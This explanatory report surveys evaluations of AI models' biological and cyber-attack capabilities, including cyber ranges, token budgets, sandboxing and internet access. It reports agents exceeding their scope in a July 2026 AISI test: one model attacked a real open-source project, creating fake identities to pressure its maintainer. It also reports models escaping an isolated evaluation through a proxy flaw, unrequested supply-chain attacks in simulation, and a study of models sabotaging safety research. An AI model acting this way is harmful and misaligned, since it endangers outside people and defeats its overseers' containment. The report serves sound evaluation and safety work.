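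The expert baseline comes from biologists who all had at least two years of Python experience and either a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The table shows average scores for the experts and for the four models that gave usable results on all three tasks.

| Who took the test | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Robot program |
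|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks. For screening evasion, however, their claim is based on these four models, because three others refused every attempt and another refused more than 90%.

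All four models scored lowest on screening evasion, although Qwen3.5 scored equally low on the robot program. Liu and colleagues attribute this to novelty, since screening evasion has no published protocol while the other two tasks draw on well-documented methods. That is plausible, but the screening task also had extra conditions to satisfy, and nobody varied novelty separately.

The experts could probably have done better. Liu and colleagues framed each task as a coding problem, which suits a model, but biologists normally design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Some of the experts' errors were programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues recommend that future baselines let experts work in their usual way.

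A program that looks right in simulation may still fail on a real robot, so the team ran code written by o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, on a real one. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the positions of the samples, then ran its code unchanged and passed back any error messages. The errors were mostly wrong names for equipment and wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model fixed them in one round. The team ran the experiment three times, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly each time.

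The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that in simulation it often submitted code without checking it thoroughly, even though it had the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the person kept returning errors until the code ran. If so, the feedback made the difference, not the physical setting. But the laboratory test also used a different robot and gave the model photographs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

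### Agents that operate biological design tools

Some biological software normally takes expertise to run, and an agent might remove that barrier. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing such software and then on using it.

When the question simply named a function, such as designing a protein, six of the seven models picked a suitable program from 53 options more than 80% of the time. The models did worse when the question described a project with some potential for harm. Refusals and content filters explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also scored lower. Lee and colleagues wrote the project questions separately instead of adding context to the simpler ones, so the project questions themselves may have been harder.

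In the operating test, the agents had to use EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The EVEscape task was to reproduce results from a published paper after the researchers had removed the relevant tables. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of the task, with up to four hours and 150 messages per attempt.

Most agents that attempted the EVEscape task could complete it, but not every time. Failures often resulted from a single misstep or a small calculation error. Refusals or content filters blocked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on every request about the Lassa virus, so the results don't show whether they could have done that version. For ESM3, Lee and colleagues scored whether the agent followed a sensible workflow, but they did not check whether the resulting proteins would function. A high score shows that the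 agent can run the program, which is only an early step towards a working design.

Adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help, probably because the failures mostly involved handling data and running software. Lee and colleagues think that even someone unfamiliar with EVEscape could have prevented many of them by checking the agent's work and asking questions. They didn't test this, but if they are right, results from agents working alone understate what a novice and an agent could do together.

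The models also had search tools of different quality. Lee and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the difference hardly mattered, because the files they supplied already contained everything the agents needed. Running the agents without search would have tested this directly.

### Computing budget as part of the environment

An agent with the right tools can still fail because it runs out of tokens or attempts. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly and ran each task five times under each condition. For each run, they recorded the number of tokens the model had used when it first solved the task. The score at a budget of t tokens is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point:

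score(t) = runs solved within t tokens ÷ all runs

One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget, provided the models don't work differently when given a smaller budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
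| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the token budget less than doubled for SWE-Bench Pro but grew more than 600-fold for HealthBench. The two largest gains also varied widely between models. Even so, the HealthBench row shows that extra tokens don't always help.

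They clearly help in cybersecurity. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on two simulated networks, found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget:

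score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Under this rule, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds b points, and so does going from 10 million to 100 million. The trend must eventually end, since no score can exceed 100%. AISI saw no plateau in that study, but McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models had levelled off on the simulated corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

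Repeated submissions raised average scores by 6 to 17 points on the five tests in the table. The benefit sometimes depended on whether the model learned that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. This feedback is realistic for many cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for biological design, where testing a design may take weeks of laboratory work.

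Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success quickly. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into ten shorter runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from about 63% to 65%. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split, because they made better use of one long run.

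Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, while results at low budgets are more relevant to someone with little money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents at several fixed levels of cost instead of reporting only their best results. Evaluators who track progress also need to test a wide range of budgets, because newer models often outperform older ones on hard tasks only when they have plenty of tokens.

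### Under-elicitation in the transcripts

A run's transcript records every action and its output, and it often shows whether a low score reflects the model or the set-up. Tool errors are usually the easiest problem to spot. *NYU CTF Bench* examined 31 conversations in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 attempted a web challenge with a hint page. The agent failed to retrieve the hint in 97% of them, although in 76% of the GPT-4 conversations it had recognised that the page might be useful. A score of zero on that challenge could easily reflect trouble fetching a web page rather than a lack of security knowledge.

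Early stopping is harder to see, because the run ends normally with an answer. The warning sign is that a model submits work without checking it, even though it had a way to, which Liu and colleagues suspected o4-mini-high of doing. A model may also get stuck. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, and nearly all the unsuccessful SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback ended this way. More tokens alone would probably not have helped those runs, but a different prompt or scaffold might have.

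Agents that run out of tokens before finishing a task should be tested again with a larger budget. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsuccessful runs with feedback had used up all their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Refusals should also be handled separately. Lee and colleagues' scaffold ended an attempt at the first refusal, even if the agent had already done part of the task, but a real user could ask again.

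Thousands of long transcripts are too many for people to read, so Lee and colleagues used language models to scan theirs for patterns and pick out runs for people to examine. When a scan reveals a fault in the set-up, the evaluator has to fix it and rerun every model, including the older ones used for comparison. Otherwise, the effect of the fix will be mistaken for an improvement in the newest model.

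## Building computer environments: from single challenges to simulated networks

To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, an evaluator has to give it something to attack. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) may need only one vulnerable machine, while a cyber range may contain dozens and take months to build. Mistakes in building either one can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

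### What a challenge needs

A basic challenge consists of an attack machine, where the model runs commands, and a target with a planted weakness and a hidden string called the flag. Designers usually run each as a container (an isolated package of software that shares its host's operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The weakness should be the only way to reach the flag. If a designer leaves a copy of the flag in an unprotected file, a model can score without attacking anything.

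In a CTF, the scoring program only has to check the flag. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes web and network tests with more elaborate checks. A model gets no credit for just claiming success. For some web attacks, the program puts a random string in a database and confirms that the model's attack can read it. On internal networks, the model has to leave a marker file on each machine it takes over, and a marker in a protected folder shows that it gained full control.

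Each attempt must start from a fresh copy of the target, because an earlier run may have changed a password or crashed a service. The evaluator also needs a log of the model's commands and the reason each run ended. AgentCyberRange's software records whether a run finished, timed out, hit a login problem or used up its steps, so that a broken connection doesn't count as a failed attack.

Someone also has to check that the intended solution works. Running the designer's own solution on a fresh copy shows that the flag is reachable, but not that anyone could find the route without inside knowledge. For this reason, Liu, Dai and colleagues left out web weaknesses that a tester could exploit only by knowing the application's private code. Ghanem's 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, reports that AISI has people attempt its custom challenges. Their results also show how hard the challenges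 are. Hundreds of players may have already tried a public challenge, which gives the same information, but players also post the solutions online.

A model may succeed in a way the designer didn't plan. AgentCyberRange's scoring program gives no credit for a web vulnerability that isn't on its list, even one of the same type as the planted one. This keeps scores comparable between models, but it can understate the danger, because an attacker can use any vulnerability that works. The agents in this study found real vulnerabilities outside the list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. An evaluator interested in risk should have a person review such finds and report them separately.

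### Why evaluators moved to ranges

AISI chose CTFs early on because they are quick to score and AISI often had little time with a model before release. Ghanem lists several ways they differ from real attacks. Most run on Linux servers, whereas company networks also contain Windows machines. The network is usually flat, so every machine can see every other, and it has few false leads and little or no monitoring. The challenge ends when the model finds the flag, so the model never has to get stolen data out or affect anything in the outside world. Much of the exploration in a real attack is also too boring for a competition, but Ghanem thinks the tedious parts probably contain some of the important bottlenecks.

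A CTF mostly isolates one skill, while a range also tests planning, memory and recovery from error. The model may read a document on one machine that explains the layout of another part of the network, then reach that part only hours later, when it may have lost the details. Some routes lead nowhere, and the model has to recognise this and go back.

Small differences in reliability also matter more in long chains. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the whole attack with probability p³². A model with p = 0.963 finishes about 30% of the time and one with p = 0.984 about 60%, though a test of single steps would barely distinguish them. A single failure is less likely to end a real run, because a model can often retry the step.

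A range needs firewalls that divide the network, several operating systems and clues that fit together across machines. Ghanem warns that ranges assembled automatically from a stock of weaknesses tend to lack this coherence. AISI runs virtual machines on its own physical servers instead of containers, which make it difficult to include Windows or realistic monitoring. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges are for training people and steer them towards one particular lesson.

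### AISI's results on planted attack paths

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF attempts. No model had completed a task at this level before April 2025. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, later gave AISI's figures on its hardest challenges as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 4.4-point difference between the two Mythos Preview figures suggests that a gap of a few points between models means little.

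AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results.

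| Range and model | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones: Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower: Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish the attack, but not whether it does so rarely or usually. The results on The Last Ones also do not clearly show that the newer Mythos Preview is better than the April version. If both had the same underlying success rate, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version never did, and this is further evidence of improvement.

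Even the low end of the interval can be worrying if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, as a model can on these ranges. An attacker with a 7% success rate would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time.

### Counting completions or steps

If an evaluator counts only completed attacks, a model that stops at step 31 gets the same score as one that stops at step 1. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, averaged 16. McFadyen and colleagues describe a coarser scale for the same range, with the 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

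The average alone also doesn't show that most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in its ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out its three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's.

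Steps also differ in difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score this before any model takes the test. Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, rates every step on five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, gathering information, staying undetected and manipulating people. It combines these into one score per step, usually between 0 and 10. A sixth capability, planning and coordination, gets one score for the whole scenario. The formula for the total can be written as:

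scenario score = O ÷ 5 + ln[1 + sum over all steps of (eˢ − 1)]

Here O is the score for planning and coordination and s is the score of each step. The exponentials make hard steps count far more than easy ones. Irregular applied the method to a ten-step scenario based on the operations of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4 and another scored 0.8. In the sum, the hardest step counts about 24 times as much as the other, whereas they would count equally if the steps were simply tallied.

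The whole scenario scored 5.4, in Irregular's medium band, although each step fell in the easy band. Planning contributed less than one point, so most of the increase comes from having to complete ten steps. The ratings are experts' judgements of how hard the tasks are for humans. A step that is hard for a person may be easy for a model, so Irregular's scores are better for describing a test than for predicting a model's result.

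A difficult early step can also keep a test from measuring how a model would do on later ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Milestones would show where the model stopped, but they couldn't provide a score for steps it never reached. The evaluator could get one by starting some runs at the entrance to the industrial part. The newer version completed the attack three times, which shows that it could handle the industrial steps, at least in this simulation.

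### A network without a planted path

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and automated security software on the machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI told the models to gain control of the research network and gave them no other guidance.

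AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, the institute announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The 95% intervals for their success rates start at about 74% and 72%, respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

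Without a planted path, nobody can prove in advance that a range has a solution. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network was secure. The two successes make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because they show that a route existed. Evaluators also can't list the steps of a route they don't know, but they can still measure partial progress by counting the machines or networks a model controls.

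The successful route depended partly on a misconfigured router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI said the models had in effect started from a position of "assumed compromise". The results therefore don't show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starting positions separately. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures still suggest that it is much weaker than the newer models.

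AISI had to switch off a set of Windows protections because they worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Ghanem had described this nested design as the way to get realistic Windows networks, but losing the protections made AISI's range less realistic in that respect.

The time limit also needs to suit the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. All 12 successful runs would have failed under the two-hour limit that AgentCyberRange uses.

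### Other range designs

Liu, Dai and colleagues built eight networks with a total of 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an intended attack path and 113 are decoys. The agents get one of three levels of help: the address of the entry point, the address and a map of the network, or both of these plus details of specific weaknesses. Comparing results across the levels helps show whether a model fails because it can't find a weakness or because it can't use one.

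GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best of the six agents tested. Over three attempts, it averaged 31.7% when given only the entry address and 46.3% with more concrete hints. These percentages correspond to about 41 scored targets, so they apparently exclude the decoys. Even with the hints, GPT-5.5 missed more than half the targets, which suggests that spotting weaknesses was not the only difficulty. Some runs may have been too short, since the agents averaged between 81 and 111 minutes of the two hours allowed.

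The logs also show problems that a CTF would not reveal. Agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. In one case, they took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the information that would have opened the next system. Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5's score without hints rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if a target counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds.

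Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is designed to locate such failures by testing models at three levels: a single task, a path of several tasks, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. If a model passes the separate tasks but fails the path that joins them, the problem probably lies in planning, memory or recovery. Irregular studies real incidents, maps the attackers' choices as a tree of possible routes, and builds new networks around that tree. It keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination.

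Some of the scenarios include recordings of meetings and simulated employees with different levels of caution. These allow attacks that begin by deceiving someone, which most CTFs leave out. The simulated employees are also another proxy, because fooling one doesn't show that a model could fool a real person. Irregular bases their behaviour on security research, but acknowledges that the simulation can't fully reproduce human factors.

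Evaluators can also start with a real system. Tests with known solutions are repeatable, but they cover only the routes that someone planted or documented. Searching for vulnerabilities in live software avoids that limit, but the results depend heavily on timing and luck, and a vulnerability can't serve as a fresh test once it has been disclosed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* therefore brings real systems into a controlled environment. AISI has had models probe a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the real ones. Such a copy includes the habits and oversights of an actual organisation, which would be hard for a designer to invent.

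### What ranges leave out

AISI says that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower lack active defenders and defensive tools, and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection but had no security team to respond, so a model could work on it for 15 hours without anyone cutting off its access. It also had no real users, cloud services or neglected old systems.

Even a small chance of detection per action could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose each conspicuous action has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. After 100 such actions, the chance of remaining undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model would finish 60% of its attacks without a defender, and detection is independent of that, it would finish about 22% with one. The model might also take fewer risks if it knew that alerts were penalized, so evaluators need to state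 the penalty in the instructions.

The other omissions can make a range easier in some ways and harder in others. Ordinary traffic can make useful information harder to find, but it can also hide an attacker. Untidy networks contain more dead ends, but often more weaknesses too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. Haigh also warns that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

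The easiest improvement is to run monitoring software and count how often a model finishes before the first serious alert. AgentCyberRange goes further: in some of its networks, an AI agent plays a defender and reacts to suspicious activity. Models in these tests got past antivirus software, a clear advance on the seven models in *PACEbench*, none of which could bypass its defences. But they also repeatedly touched honeypots, decoy services that exist to reveal intruders, which could have given them away in a monitored company.

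Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, argue that static ranges offer less resistance as models improve. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% once an automated defender could change the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive software, so outsiders should replicate the result before anyone relies on it. Even if the figures are accurate, their wide spread shows that the score depends heavily on the defender and the network.

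In attack-and-defence contests, each side protects its own machine while attacking the other's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between teams of agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 46 team results, the attacking agent gained some access in 28.3%, and the defending agent fixed at least one weakness in 54.3%.

The apparent advantage for defence depends on what counts as success. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep their services fully available, and to 15.2% when they had to keep the enemy out as well. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, although a real difference could easily go undetected with 46 results. Defenders also started with full control of their own machine, while attackers had only an address. The contest compares the two roles under one set of rules,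 and the same attacker would score differently against a different opponent.

Human defenders make this problem harder. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders, but note that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. An evaluator can restore a virtual machine between runs, but a security team will remember the last attack. Using a new team for each run avoids this, but then the evaluator can't tell differences between teams from differences between runs. Separating them would require several teams and several runs for each. If five teams each faced ten 15-hour attacks, testing one model would require 750 hours of staffed defence.

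## Simulated or live: internet access, containment and test awareness

A cyber range is a simulation, but the agent attacking it may have a real internet connection. In July 2026, AISI left the internet on while testing agents on two ranges, and some of the agents began targeting real people and organisations. AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off, as Mathur reports. An evaluator can choose a sealed simulation, a simulation with selected outside access, or the open internet. The choice determines what a model can show and who might be harmed if it misbehaves. It may also affect whether the model treats the situation as real.

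### Three levels of access

In a sealed simulation, the agent can reach only the machines the evaluator supplies. As long as the seal holds, nobody outside is at risk, and the evaluator can restore everything between runs. But the agent can't download a missing tool, read documentation or look up a recently disclosed weakness, as a real attacker would. This makes failures harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy range, but it might have done better online. Help Net Security reports that the two Astra models built or repaired their own tools on the same range, so the lack of internet access didn't stop them.

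Evaluators can also wrongly believe that a simulation is isolated from the internet. OpenAI (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in which Irregular told models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left them online. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Before each run, evaluators can check for internet access by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. They can also give fictional targets names ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register on the public internet.

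With selected access, the evaluator supplies what the agent needs and blocks the rest. The agent might get local copies of common software packages, saved copies of some websites, or an allowlist of the only outside addresses it may contact. It can then install tools but can't email strangers. But many useful sites let visitors do more than read. An agent that can download code from GitHub, a site for sharing software, can also open accounts and post there unless the evaluator blocks uploads. The software that controls the connection may also have flaws. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI models got out of an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, a program that fetches software packages from outside.

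Testing on the open internet comes closest to a real attacker's conditions, but it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, and the evaluator can't reset the internet between runs. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to widen access in stages. Agents would start on simulated networks with synthetic targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions. One advantage is that evaluators would take on the larger risk only when the sealed test leaves an important question open.

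### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

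Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs. The other five models never did, but they had only about nine runs each, so their results are limited evidence that they stay in scope. A model that goes out of scope a third of the time could still complete nine runs without doing so.

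In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target uses. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), the agent had found the project through a web search and apparently mistook it for part of the task. A human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

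No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, a set of virtual machines that separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and AISI says none tried to. The agents reached the internet through a connection that AISI had deliberately opened. Willison was surprised that AISI had run them without any network sandboxing. With the classifiers off as well, he thought it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets. AISI says it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

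Internet access also let the runs affect one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its two actions, reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol's result therefore depended partly on a different model's actions. Because the 122 runs were not independent, ordinary confidence intervals would overstate the precision of the rates.

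### Why the agents went out of scope

The agents went out of scope while trying to finish the task. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt from AISI made the range seem impossible to solve within the intended scope, though it wasn't. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of scope.

The prompt was also incomplete. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who thought the behaviour clearly went beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". AISI hadn't thought it necessary to forbid deceiving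 outsiders, partly because the models had gone through alignment training, which is meant to make them respect such limits without being told.

Nobody was watching the runs with a dedicated monitor. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the out-of-scope behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the timeline of the most serious case covers 34.5 hours. The behaviour might have continued for longer if the agent had never used Tor.

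AISI didn't vary these conditions separately in July, so we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed. Rerunning the task in a sealed copy with a corrected prompt, and then with explicit limits as well, would help separate their effects.

### Three lessons and later changes

AISI drew three lessons. It will add fine-grained network controls to its ranges and require evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It will introduce monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. It will also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, by limiting in advance what the model could do and checking that each task has clear instructions and can be solved by the intended route.

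Live monitors need to block some actions rather than just flag them, because agents act quickly. If an agent acts every 20 seconds and a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent can take 30 more actions before the person responds. It would be safer to let the agent read permitted pages freely but hold any attempt to post, send a message or register an account until a person approves it. This would slow some runs, so an evaluator who sets a time limit should exclude the time the agent spends waiting for approval.

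In October, AISI (2026) said it had worked extensively on security, sandboxing and monitoring since the incident, and that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without internet access. The tests on Zero Energy fit that account, although in its August report AISI wrote of justifying access rather than ending it. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the two were still settling the review's scope in August.

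OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and how it sets conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

US agencies turned similar lessons into voluntary guidance in October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that NIST and two US security agencies recommend a strict allowlist, with any necessary outside access going through a monitored gateway. They also suggest placing canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. They advise operators to have a shutdown policy in case the monitor fails, and to confirm that the monitor, logs and shutdown controls work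 before restarting an agent.

The agencies also want operators to attack their own containment before relying on it. AISI had already begun doing this. In March 2026, it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and in July it described using leading models to search its research platform for configuration errors. These exercises might not have flagged July's internet connection as a fault, because AISI had opened it on purpose. Evaluators therefore also need to review intended permissions as models become more capable. AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

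### Emulated tools and simulated services

An evaluator who wants to see how an agent would use a real service can build an imitation. The easiest kind to make is an emulated tool, in which a language model writes what the tool would have returned. ToolEmu, released in 2023, is an early example. If an agent asks a banking tool to transfer money, the emulator reads a description of the tool and writes a plausible reply without contacting a bank. Another language model judges whether the agent's conduct was risky. The evaluator doesn't have to program each tool, so they can easily test many unusual situations.

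An emulated tool has no real system behind it, so it may list a file in one reply and report in the next that the file doesn't exist. It also can't show whether an attack would work. Emulation is therefore better for testing whether an agent would attempt something than whether it would succeed. Testing what an agent would attempt has become more common in evaluations of tool use. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmarks moved from checking individual function calls to whole tasks, and how recent ones also test whether the agent follows safety rules.

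A fully simulated service is working software that keeps track of what has happened. In an imitation of a code-sharing site, an account the agent opens will still exist an hour later, and other simulated users can reply to the agent's comments. This takes more work to build because the agent may look at any part of the site, and a project with no history or a user with no earlier posts can reveal that the site is fake.

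Simulated services also let evaluators test behaviour that would be unsafe in reality. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. AISI has built a scaffold, based on the open-source tool Petri, that simulates realistic deployment settings for such tests.

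### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a test, run entirely in simulation, of whether models would launch supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. If AISI ran the latter two models 48 times each, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, the 95% intervals would be about 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17% to 44% for Astra.

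These figures measure propensity, because AISI counted attacks the model chose to carry out without being asked. They don't show how often Astra would succeed if a user told it to carry out such an attack. AISI counted an attack as complete only if it worked in the simulation, so Astra may have tried in more than 29.2% of runs.

The rate also applies to particular test conditions. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that knows earlier attempts failed has more reason to look for another route than one that is just starting.

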